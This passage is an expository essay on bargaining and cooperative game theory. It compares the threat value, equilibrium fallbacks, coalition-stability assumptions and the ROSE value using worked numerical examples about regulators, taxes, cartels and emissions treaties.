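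In a more practical case, two firms with different unit costs plan to collude, and each could flood the market and leave the other with nothing. Suppose the low-cost firm would earn 100 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm 64. If they collude, they can earn 100 by having the low-cost firm produce everything. Neither firm can guarantee itself anything, so the worst-case rule gives each 50. Kohlberg and Neyman find this nonsensical because flooding the market hurts a firm more when its costs are higher. Nash's solution gives the high-cost firm half of its own monopoly profit, or 32, and the low-cost firm the remaining 68.

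### More than two parties

John Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to larger groups in 1963. Imagine that the parties divide into two camps, a coalition S and everyone else, and that each camp acts as a single player. The threat power of S, written δ(S), is the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee over the other camp:

δ(S) = max over x, min over y, of (total payoff to S − total payoff to everyone else)

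The other camp's threat power is the same number with the sign reversed. The grand coalition has no opponents, so its threat power is the largest total available.

When a coalition chooses a threat, it cares about its lead over the other camp instead of its own payoff. Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1987) explain in *Power and Public Goods* that threats serve only to influence the final compromise, and nobody carries them out once the parties agree. Lowering the other camp's payoff is therefore as useful as raising one's own. The same threat is best for all members of the coalition.

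Harsanyi's procedure for turning these figures into shares was complicated. Kohlberg and Neyman proved that it reduces to a simple formula. With n parties, the share of party i is

γᵢ = (1/n) × (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)

where δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of all the coalitions of size k that include i. The result is the threat value. For the laboratory in variant A, the only coalition of size one has a threat power of 50 and the only coalition of size two has a threat power of 120, so its share is (50 + 120)/2 = 85. The outsider alone has a threat power of −50, and its share is (−50 + 120)/2 = 35.

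Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, illustrate the rule with its formula for three parties. Each party gets a third of the total, plus a third of the difference between its threat power when it stands alone and the average threat power of the other two when each stands alone.

Adding parties can strengthen a threat. Suppose one party, the spoiler, can either cooperate, so that it and three partners earn 1 each, or refuse, so that nobody earns anything. On its own, the spoiler would refuse, because cooperating would leave it 2 behind the partners' total, and its threat power is 0. With one partner on its side, the two camps earn the same either way, so its threat power is still 0. With two partners, it would cooperate and lead by 3 to 1, and with all three the total is 4. The spoiler's share is the average of 0, 0, 2 and 4, which is 1.5, and each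 partner gets 0.83.

If refusing also lowers the spoiler's own payoff by c, its share falls to 1.5 − c/4. Once c reaches 2, the threat no longer raises its share, and everyone gets 1. For any smaller c, the spoiler's share is larger than a partner's, although no outcome of the game gives the spoiler more than a partner. This cannot happen with two parties, because one of the axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value is that a player whose payoff is always higher than the other's must not get the smaller share. Kohlberg and Neyman attribute the difference to the spoiler's ability to play some opponents off against others.

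A party with no choices to make may also have to pay the others. In another of their examples, players 1 and 2 each choose between two options, and player 3 makes no choice. All three players earn 2 each if players 1 and 2 both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The threat value gives players 1 and 2 about 2.22 each and player 3 about 1.56, so player 3 pays each of the others about 0.22 to keep them from coordinating on something worse.

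### The axiom of balanced threats

Harsanyi's rule was a procedure, and Kohlberg and Neyman asked which assumptions someone must accept to use it. Four of these assumptions are Shapley's efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity axioms, restated for games in which players choose strategies.

The fifth axiom, balanced threats, is new. It requires that if every coalition has a threat power of zero, every player gets zero. This includes the grand coalition, so the axiom applies only when there is no money to share and cooperation can only move payoffs around. Kohlberg and Neyman motivate it with a public official who might use an office to shift rewards from one group to another. If no one, including the official, can shift rewards, then no one's position has any value.

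Only the threat value satisfies these five axioms. The proof first shows that the shares depend only on the threat powers. For any two games with identical threat powers, there is a third game whose threat powers are the negatives of theirs. Playing the third game alongside either of the first two brings every threat power to zero, so by balanced threats every player gets zero from each combination. By additivity, each player's share in either original game must then be the negative of their share in the third game, so the two original games have the same shares. The rest of the proof breaks the table of threat powers into simple pieces whose shares the other axioms determine, much as the three towns' savings broke into two savings of 10.

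The worst-case rule keeps the other four axioms but replaces balanced threats with a condition called balanced security levels. Under that condition, everyone gets zero if each coalition can guarantee itself exactly as much as its opponents can guarantee themselves. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether we measure a coalition's strength by the lead it can guarantee or by the totals that it and its opponents can each guarantee separately.

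A table of threat powers is not a characteristic function, because a characteristic function must assign zero to the empty coalition, and the table assigns it minus the total. In *Games of Threats*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2018) proved that Shapley's four axioms still lead to a single division for such tables. In *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?*, Osborne (1984) credits the economist Reinhard Selten with an earlier proof, from different axioms, that the solution is unique when utility is transferable.

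### What a regulator's approval is worth

Kohlberg and Neyman apply the threat value to officials who could demand bribes. In the main example, each of many firms has a project worth 1. A regulator who gains nothing from the projects can approve all of them or none.

Suppose the regulator sides with a fraction x of the firms. If x is more than half, this coalition does best when the regulator approves, and it leads the other firms by x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 of the total output. If x is less than half, approval would put the coalition behind, so the regulator refuses and the lead is zero. When there are many firms, the formula gives equal weight to every x between 0 and 1, so the regulator gets the average lead, which is 25% of all output, and each firm keeps 75% of its own.

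A regulator who could approve or refuse each project separately would get 50%. It could approve its allies' projects and refuse everyone else's, for a lead of x, which averages one half. A blanket refusal gives the regulator less power because it also hurts its allies.

The regulators' share also depends on how many there are and whether the firms need all of them to agree. The table gives their combined share of output.

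| Number of regulators | All must approve | Any one can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 42% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 53% | 3.1% |

The 8.3% figure is one-twelfth, rounded, which Kohlberg and Neyman give as about 8.5%. When two regulators must both approve, either can stop everything. When one approval is enough, a regulator's refusal has no effect if the other approves. As the number of required approvals grows, nearly all the output goes to the regulators. Adding a second required signature to a licensing system as a safeguard therefore also adds a second person whom the firms may have to pay.

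Competition can also work against the firms. If an official can grant only one licence and n applicants have equally profitable projects, the official's position is worth n/(n + 1) of one project's profit, which is half with one applicant and 90% with nine. Unequal projects weaken the official, because refusing the better project means approving a worse one or none. If one project is worth 12 and the other 6, the official's position is worth 7, compared with 8 if both were worth 12.

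The earlier version of the paper adds penalties. Suppose a regulator who refuses approval without a good reason faces an expected punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output. Kohlberg and Neyman calculate that this multiplies the value of the regulator's position by (1 − c)². An expected punishment of half the lost output would cut the regulator's share from 25% to about 6%. This is a proportionally larger reduction than in the two-party example, where a cost equal to half the damage only halves the gain from the threat, from 30 to 15. Punishment makes each refusal less useful and also reduces the number of coalitions for which refusing makes sense.

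These figures are predictions from a model in which everybody bargains efficiently and bribes move freely. Kohlberg and Neyman do not compare them with data on actual bribes. They offer the calculation as a measure of how strong the temptation is. They have a wide range of positions in mind, such as a small lender who can hold up the restructuring of a large loan, or a minor shareholder who can sue a company's directors.

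The same method can also value help that a party might withhold. In one example, firm 1 develops an add-on for firm 2's product and earns 4 if both firms choose the same technology and the market favours it. The market favours their choice half the time, and firm 2 earns nothing either way. By choosing its technology at random, firm 2 could cut firm 1's expected profit from 2 to 1, and its share is half of that damage, 0.5. If a third firm knows which technology the market will favour, the total rises to 4, and firms 1, 2 and 3 get 2, 1 and 1. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, competition cuts the informed firms' shares to 0.33 each, and firm 2's share rises to 1.33.

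### Taxes and the power to destroy one's own wealth

The best-known economic application of the threat value concerns taxation. In *Power and Taxes*, Kurz and Aumann (1977) model a democracy in which a majority sets the taxes, but each citizen keeps a basic right that prevents the majority from taking everything. As Osborne describes the model, any majority can expropriate the rest of the population, and a minority can respond by destroying what it owns, for example by going on strike. Neither side carries out its threat, and the tax system is a compromise that reflects what each group could have done.

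Kurz and Aumann found that the marginal tax rate, the share that the state takes of an extra dollar of wealth, is always at least 50%. A simplified version of the model, in which everyone values each extra dollar equally, shows where that figure comes from. Citizens arrive one at a time in random order, as in Shapley's formula. The first half add nothing, because they join a minority, which ends up with nothing. Later arrivals join an existing majority and add their own income. The person who turns the minority into a majority secures the income of everyone who came before, which is half of the national income, and everyone is equally likely to be that person.

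On average, then, each citizen gets half of their own income plus half of the average income. Someone who earns 200 in a country where the average is 100 ends up with 150, and someone who earns nothing ends up with 50. This is a 50% tax whose proceeds everyone shares equally. If minorities could not destroy their wealth, any majority would secure the whole national income, and the same calculation would give every citizen the average, a tax of 100%. Citizens therefore keep half of their own income because they could destroy it, even though nobody does.

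Osborne tested this logic by adding land to the model. People can refuse to work, but they cannot destroy their land, so a majority that seizes it can still farm it. In Osborne's model, the marginal tax rate on land is always higher than the rate on labour because landowners can threaten less damage. Standard tax theory also recommends taxing land more heavily, but because the tax does not reduce the supply of land. Osborne also found that both rates fall if the group that sets taxes needs more than a simple majority.

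The original model does not assume transferable utility, since an extra dollar may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one. The usual method without that assumption, which Shapley also devised, multiplies each person's utility by a weight and calculates the threat value as if people could transfer the weighted utility. The weights are valid only if the parties can reach the resulting division without such transfers. This method gives one answer with two parties, but there can be several with more. Kohlberg and Neyman note that game theorists have argued at length about whether it is sound.

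Snyder (1985) points out that the model has a unique solution but that little can be said in general about the tax schedule, which may be progressive or regressive. Gardner (1984), in *Power and Taxes in the USSR*, applied the theory to the Soviet Union between 1925 and 1929 and estimated that the peasants held 12% of the power and the party centre 44%.

A later result shows that the power to vote does not always carry a threat. Aumann and colleagues replaced private income with public goods that everyone can enjoy, and found that the distribution of votes has no effect on which goods the society produces. If television fans can vote and book lovers cannot, the model predicts the same mix of programmes and libraries as if the voting rights were reversed. A bare majority has a lot of threat power when it can take the minority's income, but almost none when both camps are about the same size,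 have similar members and enjoy the same goods, because no choice can then put one camp far ahead of the other.

### Pricing a position before the game begins

Kohlberg and Neyman describe the threat value as an evaluation, made before play, of what each player's position is worth. A company deciding whether to build in a city needs such a figure to know how much the permit office could extract from it, and a government that wants to deter bribery needs one to know how large a bribe its penalties must outweigh. A laboratory that assumed outsiders stay idle, and so expected to pay the outsider 10, would be badly prepared for a demand of 35.

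For these purposes, the threat value has clear advantages over the rules based on a partition function. It derives the table's entries for the case of no deal from the actions open to each side, so nobody has to choose them. It also counts what a party would lose by carrying out its own threat, which the worst-case rule ignores. It never gives a party less than its security level, and a party never loses by gaining a new option.

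The main objection is that the rule rewards threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the talks in variant A have failed. The outsider can stay idle and get 0, or commit sabotage and get −10, so it will stay idle. If the laboratory foresees this, it can refuse any demand above 10, and it is hard to see why it would pay 35. The two-by-two games have the same feature. In the first of them, player 1 always does better by playing Up, and if the players act separately the outcome is (1, 5). The threat value still shifts 2 from player 2 to player 1 because player 1 could make a move that would lower its own payoff.

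Kohlberg and Neyman accept that the threat to play Down is not credible in a purely competitive analysis, where each player acts alone. They reply that the threat value instead describes players negotiating, openly or tacitly, over a joint plan and side payments. They argue that player 2 cannot ignore the threat in such a negotiation. They add that Shapley's original value also depends on the threat, and that other economists have found that inferior strategies affect negotiated outcomes.

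This reply clarifies what the threat value is meant to measure, but not why player 2 should believe the threat. Nash assumes that the players declare their threats in the first stage and carry them out if the second stage fails. That is reasonable for a party that can bind itself in advance, for instance through a law or a contract with a third party, but the threat value is probably too high for a party that can't.

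Part of the disagreement is also about what "credible" means. In the earlier version of their paper, Kohlberg and Neyman call a threat not credible when carrying it out would hurt the party making it more than the target. By that test, the outsider's threat in variant A is credible, because the outsider would lose 10 and the laboratory would lose 60. The usual test is whether the outsider would want to carry out the threat after a refusal. The threat fails that test because sabotage would leave the outsider worse off, even if only slightly.

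## Third position: assume outsiders do what serves them once talks fail

The threat value gives the outsider in variant A a share of 35 because of something it could do but would not want to do. The third position ignores such threats. Its disagreement point is the set of payoffs that would result if the talks failed and each party then did what was best for itself.

Game theorists call the result of such choices a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing only its own choice. In variant A, the outsider would stay idle because sabotage would hurt it, so the disagreement point is 100 and 0 and the division is again 110 and 10. In variant B, the outsider would gain from sabotage, so the disagreement point is 40 and 15 and the shares are again 72.5 and 47.5.

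The outsider's share jumps when sabotage starts to benefit the outsider. The share is 10 if sabotage leaves the outsider worse off by 1, and 40.5 if it leaves the outsider better off by 1. Over the same range, the threat value rises only from 39.5 to 40.5. A laboratory that slightly misjudges the outsider's costs could therefore misjudge its own payment by about 30.

The two colluding firms from the previous section, with monopoly profits of 100 and 64, also divide their profits differently under this assumption. Neither would benefit from flooding the market. If the price falls in a straight line as sales rise and each firm chooses its own output, they earn 64 and 16 as competitors. Colluding adds 20, which they split equally, so the low-cost firm gets 74 and the high-cost firm 26, compared with 68 and 32 under the threat value.

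Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, use the example of two competing firms to argue against worst-case figures. Either firm could push the other's profit to zero, so an agreement based on those figures could leave one firm with almost nothing. That firm would not sign, because it could expect to earn its ordinary competitive profit if it broke off the talks.

A credible threat can affect the deal without changing the disagreement point. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) distinguish what a party gets while nothing happens from what it would get by leaving. They cite Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's 1989 argument that a bargainer will leave only if it would get more by leaving than from the deal on offer, so the option to leave matters only when the deal would otherwise be worse than leaving.

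Suppose the outsider in variant B can commit sabotage only by ending the talks for good. Without that option it would get 10. Leaving would earn it 15, so the laboratory has to raise its offer to 15 and keeps 105. The outsider gets 47.5 only if it can keep doing damage, and profiting from it, while the talks are stalled.

### Three assumptions about the countries left behind

With more than two parties, someone who leaves also has to predict how the others will group themselves. Suppose three countries can cut their emissions. Each gains 1 from every unit of abatement, whichever country does it, and pays half the square of its own abatement. If the countries abate q₁, q₂ and q₃, country i gets

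q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − ½qᵢ²

The next unit of abatement costs a country q when it is already abating q. A country acting alone abates 1 unit, the point where the next unit costs as much as the country gains from it. Members of a treaty count the gains to all members, so each abates 2 in a treaty of two and 3 in a treaty of three. If all three countries cooperate, total abatement is 9 and each gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 after costs. If all act alone, each gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

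A country that leaves the three-country treaty abates 1 whatever the others do. Its payoff depends on how they respond, and there are three standard assumptions about this. Under alpha, the others do whatever hurts it most. Under gamma, they break up and each acts alone. Under delta, they stay together and do what is best for the pair. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, used these assumptions to define when a set of coalitions is stable.

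| Assumption | What the other two do | Payoff to the country that leaves | Share that a stable treaty can give one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Abate nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Gamma | Abate 1 each | 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| Delta | Abate 2 each | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The last column describes the core, the set of divisions that no country or group of countries could improve on by leaving. The countries have 13.5 to divide under the treaty. Under alpha, almost any division is stable because leaving is so unattractive. Under delta, only an equal division is stable, and even then a country loses nothing by leaving.

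Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reject alpha for pollution treaties. Countries that pollute as much as possible to punish a neighbour may hurt themselves, and the neighbour has no reason to expect this punishment. Alpha also rules out very few outcomes. Karl-Göran Mäler found in 1989 that when countries can emit without limit, every efficient outcome is in the core, and he concluded that the core was useless for studying acid rain.

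Chander and Tulkens use gamma instead, and prove that a stable treaty then exists under certain conditions, such as when each country's gain per unit of abatement is constant or when all countries value clean air equally. In the treaty their proof constructs, each country pays what it would spend on abatement without a treaty, plus a share of the extra cost proportional to its gain from one more unit of abatement.

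Suppose country 1 gains 2 per unit and countries 2 and 3 gain only 0.5 each. Efficiency still requires each country to abate 3, at a cost of 4.5 each. Without side payments, countries 2 and 3 would each get 0, which is less than the 1.375 they would get with no treaty. The Chander–Tulkens rule has country 1 pay 2.5 to each of them. Country 1 then gets 8.5, compared with 4 with no treaty, and the others get 2.5 each.

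Cooperation is harder to sustain under delta. With four identical countries, full cooperation gives each country 8, but a country that leaves gets 9.5 if the other three stay together. In this game, no treaty with more than three members is stable under delta, however many countries there are. The same pattern appears outside pollution. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) studies a game among firms in which the core is never empty under gamma, but is empty under delta when there are very many firms or when more than two firms have nearly equal costs.

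### Would the others stay together?

Under both gamma and delta, outsiders do what is best for themselves once they have grouped, but there is no test of whether they would want to be in those groups. Ray and Vohra add one. They start with every party alone and work up to larger coalitions, checking at each step whether some members would gain by breaking away, given what would happen next. A party that considers leaving has to predict whether those left behind will split up too.

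In the game with three identical countries, the remaining two get 3 each if they stay together and 2.5 each if they split. They would stay together, so delta is the right prediction.

A cartel of three identical firms gives the opposite result. In the units used earlier, the cartel earns 1/4, or 1/12 per firm. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that left earns 1/9 and the others earn 1/18 each. But if those two also split, all three earn 1/16. Since 1/16 is more than 1/18, the two would split. The cartel therefore holds, because a firm that left would earn 1/16 instead of 1/12.

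Ray and Vohra computed the outcome for cartels of up to nine firms. Full cooperation breaks down with five to eight firms but is possible with any other number in that range. They explain that a full coalition survives when the smaller coalitions that might replace it would fall apart, and that whether it survives can change back and forth as the number of firms grows.

We can apply the same test to the partition function from the first position, so that the weight on an alliance between B and C depends on whether they would want one. If A left, B and C would gain by uniting, so A's share is 73.3. In the version where they would lose 20 by uniting, they would stay apart, and A's share is 96.7.

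Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends gamma by assuming that coalitions can merge as well as break apart, and that parties care about their final outcome. In the abatement game, the two remaining countries might split and accept 2.5 each for a while if they expected this to bring the third country back, since each would then get 4.5. Ray and Vohra do not allow separated parties to rejoin, and acknowledge that this leaves out a serious issue. Gamma is therefore more plausible for countries that are patient and can reopen talks than for countries that must settle the matter once.

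Members could also try to make the gamma assumption hold by signing a treaty that dissolves if any of them leaves. This would cut a leaver's payoff from 4.5 to 2.5. But the remaining two would then want to sign a new treaty with each other, and the clause wouldn't deter a member who expected that.

### When full cooperation does not form

Economists often assume that parties who know all the facts and can sign any contract will reach an agreement that wastes nothing. Ray and Vohra show that this can fail with three parties. In their example, each party gets 2.6 if all act alone. If two cooperate and one stays out, the pair get 2.7 each and the outsider gets 3.7. Every agreement among all three gives someone less than 3.7, and that party does better by leaving, because the other two will still cooperate. So two parties cooperate and the third stays out, even though another outcome would be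 better for all three.

Vohra and Ray find the same problem in an abatement game like the one above, except that each country's cost is a third of the cube of its abatement. With three identical countries, full cooperation gives each 3.46. A country that leaves gets 3.50, because the other two still prefer to cooperate. Keeping all three in would take 10.49 in total, but full cooperation produces only 10.39, so no system of side payments can do it. The result is a treaty with two members.

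In *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, Maskin (2016) works through the bargaining in the public good example from the first position. Players 1 and 2 can earn 12 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 13, and players 2 and 3 can earn 14. All three together can earn 24, and anyone left out of a pair gets 9. Player 1 arrives first and tries to recruit player 2. If player 2 refuses, the two compete for player 3. Player 1 would pay player 3 up to 4, since their pair earns 13 and player 1 could get 9 by staying out. Player 2 would pay up to 5, since a pair with player 3 earns 14. Player 2 therefore recruits player 3 for 4 and keeps 10.

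Player 1 must therefore offer player 2 at least 10. Player 3 can get 9 by staying out, so it needs at least 9 to join. That would leave player 1 with 5, so it does better by letting players 2 and 3 form a pair and getting 9 on its own. Maskin reports a similar result for the other five orders of arrival.

In 2003 Maskin had also claimed that full cooperation forms when no party benefits from cooperation among others. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (De Clippel and Serrano, 2008) gives a counterexample with four players and no externalities. Under Maskin's procedure, the players form two pairs that earn 110 in total, though all four together could earn 120, so the order of bargaining can cause waste by itself.

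De Clippel and Serrano still agree that externalities are an important cause. They let players choose whom to negotiate with, then divide each group's earnings by a rule that extends the Shapley value. With this setup, the first player in Maskin's example again has a reason to stay out.

Full cooperation between the laboratory and the outsider does not break down in this way. If one leaves, the other has no one left to cooperate with, so both can gain from an agreement.

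### Choosing among several equilibria

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposes an equilibrium fallback in an online essay, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. With such a fallback, each party would still want to carry out its part after talks failed. Diffractor objects that under the threat value, each party picks its fallback only because the other side will make concessions to avoid it. If talks sometimes really failed, the party would regret that choice.

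Accepting this means giving up the axiom that a party cannot lose by gaining a new option, which is one of the axioms behind the coco value (the two-party threat value). If the outsider in variant A could only commit sabotage, it would get 35, because the disagreement point would be 40 and −10. Being able to stay idle as well lowers its share to 10. Diffractor's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. A driver with no steering wheel does well because the other driver has to swerve, and would do worse with a working wheel.

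Diffractor recommends a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. In a correlated equilibrium, each party receives a recommended choice based on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and no party gains by ignoring its recommendation. These equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and choosing randomly between two of them gives another correlated equilibrium.

Diffractor admits two large problems. One is that many games have several equilibria. Consider a version of Chicken with these payoffs, player 1's first:

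| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two players can get at most 12 in total. If the fallback is that player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, the disagreement point is 7 and 2, and splitting the remaining 3 equally gives them 8.5 and 3.5. Reversing the roles reverses the shares. If a coin decides who goes straight, each player gets 4.5 on average in the fallback and 6 in the agreement. All three fallbacks are correlated equilibria, so player 1's share could be anything from 3.5 to 8.5. The threat value gives a single answer, 6 each.

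Diffractor also sees no clear way to choose each coalition's worth when the proposal is extended to more than two parties. The coalition could play an equilibrium against everyone else acting as one team, or against everyone else acting separately. This is the choice between delta and gamma again, but with several possible equilibria in each case. Diffractor calls the proposal unsatisfying and treats the question as open.

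One suggestion in the comments on Diffractor's essay is to use whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. Parties that reach an agreement never find out what would have happened without one, so the estimate would have to come from cases in which talks failed.

### Choosing to be credible

Another reply in the comments is that the credibility test itself is questionable, because the outsider can choose a policy before the talks begin. Under updateless decision theory, for example, an agent follows the policy that looked best in advance, even if one step would hurt the agent when the time comes to take it. If the laboratory gives in to a policy of committing sabotage after any refusal, the outsider in variant A gets its larger share without having to carry out the sabotage.

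An outsider without such resolve could change its own incentives. Suppose that in variant A it deposits 11 with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it stays idle after a refusal. It would then lose 11 by staying idle but only 10 by sabotage, so it would prefer sabotage. The disagreement point becomes 40 and −10, and an equal split of the gain gives 85 and 35, the same as the threat value. The two positions therefore give the same division once a party can bind itself in this way.

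Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study two parties who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's original model, because the parties' relationship continues after a refusal.

*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* describes related models of wage bargaining in which a union that rejects an offer decides separately whether to strike. These models have several equilibria, and in some the union strikes before the two sides agree. A strike that costs the union money today can still serve its interests if it affects later offers.

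The laboratory can commit itself too. If it visibly binds itself first to pay no more than 10, the outsider gains nothing from a deposit, because the laboratory will refuse anyway and the outsider must then choose between losing 10 and losing 11. If the outsider binds itself first, the laboratory does better to accept 85 than to refuse and earn 40. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early. If each commits before learning what the other has done, the laboratory gets 40 and the outsider gets −10, a total of 30 from a project that could have earned them 120.

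## Fourth position: use a rule that gives threats no reward

The laboratory and the outsider both rush to commit themselves because a threat earns money if the other side believes it. The fourth position tries to remove that reward. For example, suppose a button costs its owner nothing to press and destroys $1,000 of someone else's payoff. Under the threat value, owning the button is worth $500 in negotiations even though nobody presses it, while under a rule of the fourth kind it is worth nothing.

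In *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (2007), Dasgupta and Maskin studied how the power to destroy possible outcomes affects bargaining between two parties. In September 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, under which one form of this power has no effect.

### How a new option can lower a party's share

Like the equilibrium fallback, this kind of rule has to break action monotonicity, the axiom that a party's share never falls when it gains a new option. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* defends this by arguing that even if we might pay a lot to someone who cannot avoid hurting us, we aren't obliged to pay someone who has harmless alternatives.

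In the earlier game of Chicken, a new option can leave a player worse off. If driver 1 has no steering wheel, driver 2 swerves. The payoffs are then 7 for driver 1 and 2 for driver 2, and the ROSE value gives driver 1 the full 7. If driver 1 gets a working wheel, the two drivers are in identical positions and receive 6 each.

The threat value, by contrast, gives driver 1 less without a steering wheel (4.5) than with one (6). Without the wheel, driver 1 cannot swerve, so driver 2 can threaten a crash that would leave both with equal payoffs. They therefore split the available 9 equally.

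### When one side can only pay

The ROSE value is simplest when one party chooses an action and the other can only offer money. Suppose the acting party's favourite action is worth 41 to it. The payer offers to bring its payoff to just over 41 if it takes the action with the largest total payoff instead, and keeps everything else. Ignoring the extra cent, the shares are

acting party: its own largest possible payoff

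payer: the largest total payoff − the acting party's largest possible payoff

In the running example, we can treat the laboratory as the side that can only pay. In variant A, the outsider can get at most 0 without a side payment, so the division is 120 for the laboratory and 0 for the outsider. In variant B, the outsider could earn 15 from sabotage, so the division is 105 and 15. The formula does not include the damage to the laboratory, so the outsider would still get 15 if sabotage in variant B destroyed 99 of the laboratory's earnings instead of 60.

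The outsider does get its costs back. If joining cost it 5, the laboratory would have to pay it 5 to bring its net payoff to zero, and would keep 115.

The next table compares the outsider's share under three rules as sabotage becomes more attractive to the outsider. The equilibrium fallback is the rule from the third position.

| Outsider's payoff from sabotage | Threat value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
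|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (variant A) | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 | 39.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 1 |
| 15 (variant B) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 15 |

The ROSE value avoids the jump in the middle column. An outsider that starts to enjoy sabotage slightly gets slightly more money.

### Why only one division fits

For this one-sided case, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only division that satisfies five axioms:

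1. Each party gets at least its security level.
2. The shares add up to the largest total available.
3. Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
4. Giving a party a costless power to destroy payoffs changes nothing.
5. The acting party's share does not fall when it gains an action.

The fifth axiom keeps action monotonicity, but only for the acting party. The payer cannot gain actions, so the problem with the driver who acquires a steering wheel cannot arise.

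The proof changes the game in steps. We can follow it in variant B, where the claim is that the shares must be 105 and 15.

The argument begins with a different game, in which the outsider can press a button that gives the laboratory 105 and the outsider 15. The outsider also keeps any original action that leaves the laboratory with at least 105. The only such action is joining, which gives the laboratory 120 and the outsider 0. The laboratory is therefore sure of at least 105, and the outsider can be sure of 15 by pressing the button. These guarantees add up to the full 120, so the first two axioms give the laboratory 105 and the outsider 15.

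If the outsider then becomes able to destroy any part of either side's payoff at no loss to itself, the shares stay at 105 and 15 by the fourth axiom.

The next step restores the missing actions, sabotage and staying idle. Sabotage gives the laboratory 40 and the outsider 15, which the outsider could already produce by pressing the button and destroying 65 of the laboratory's payoff. Staying idle gives them 100 and 0, which the outsider could produce by pressing the button and destroying 5 of the laboratory's payoff and all of its own. Both actions are therefore duplicates, and by the third axiom restoring them changes nothing.

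The last step removes the button and the power to destroy. The outsider now has fewer options, so by the fifth axiom it gets no more than 15. It can still earn 15 from sabotage, so by the first axiom it gets at least 15. The laboratory gets the remaining 105. The outsider now has exactly the actions it had in variant B, which completes the proof.

The equilibrium fallback fails the fifth axiom. Under that rule, an outsider that gains 1 from sabotage gets 40.5. Suppose it then discovers a harmless activity that is worth 2 to it and leaves the laboratory with its usual 100. It would now choose the harmless activity after a refusal, so the disagreement point becomes 100 and 2, and its share drops from 40.5 to 11. Under the ROSE value, its share rises from 1 to 2.

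### When both sides can act

With two active parties, each can commit to a plan and then pay the other to respond well. Suppose player 1 commits to a plan x. Player 2 could respond in whatever way is best for itself, so player 1 has to pay it enough to match that payoff. In return, player 2 chooses the response with the largest total payoff, and player 1 keeps the rest. The most player 1 can get in this way is its extractable surplus:

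e₁ = max over x of [ max over y of the total payoff − max over y of player 2's payoff ]

Here y is player 2's response, and either plan may include random choices. If s is the largest total payoff and e₂ is player 2's extractable surplus, the ROSE values are

½s + ½(e₁ − e₂) for player 1, and ½s − ½(e₁ − e₂) for player 2.

This is the threat value's formula with extractable surplus in place of the guaranteed lead. A lead grows when the opponent's payoff falls, but extractable surplus does not. If player 1 has a button that destroys 10 of player 2's payoff whatever player 2 does, pressing it lowers both terms in the square brackets by 10, so their difference stays the same.

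The formula also describes a coin toss to decide which party commits first. The winner can claim its extractable surplus. The other party then offers the winner exactly that amount in exchange for the best joint plan, and keeps whatever is left. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets from winning and losing the toss. In Chicken, the winner commits to going straight and can claim 7. The loser proposes that both swerve, guarantees the winner 7 and keeps 5, so each driver gets 6 on average.

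The loser of the toss may know the winner's probabilities but not the move the winner's random choice produces. Otherwise the average can leave a player below his security level. Suppose Alice and Bob each name heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Alice may also pass, which wins her 0.5 from Bob. If the second player saw the first player's move, Alice would get 0.5 going first and 1 going second, or 0.75 on average. Bob can hold Alice to 0.5 in the original game by choosing heads or tails at random, so the 0.75 average would leave him below his security level.

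The order of moves also accounts for much of the rule's resistance to threats. The second player could try to get ahead by announcing in advance how it will respond to each plan, and the first player could answer with a policy for dealing with such announcements. Diffractor expects every further level to end in the same demand, to give in or suffer as much damage as possible, and therefore stops at the lowest level, where the second player chooses its best response. The rule thus resists threats partly by assumption, because its formula does not cover a player who can bind itself to a policy of retaliation.

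The results differ from those of the earlier rules. In the first of Kohlberg and Neyman's two-by-two games, player 1 could destroy everything by playing Down, and the threat value gives each player 3. Player 1's extractable surplus is 1 and player 2's is 5, so the ROSE values are 1 and 5, the same as if Down did not exist. For the two colluding firms with monopoly profits of 100 and 64, under the same assumptions about prices as before, the ROSE values are 78.8 and 21.2. The high-cost firm's 21.2 is less than the 26 it gets under the equilibrium fallback and the 32 it gets under the threat value.

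### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

The ROSE value is also related to a method for dealing with people who have a different idea of what is fair. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who accepts every offer encourages offers of $1. Rejecting everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but both get nothing whenever the proposer offers $4 and sincerely thinks it is fair.

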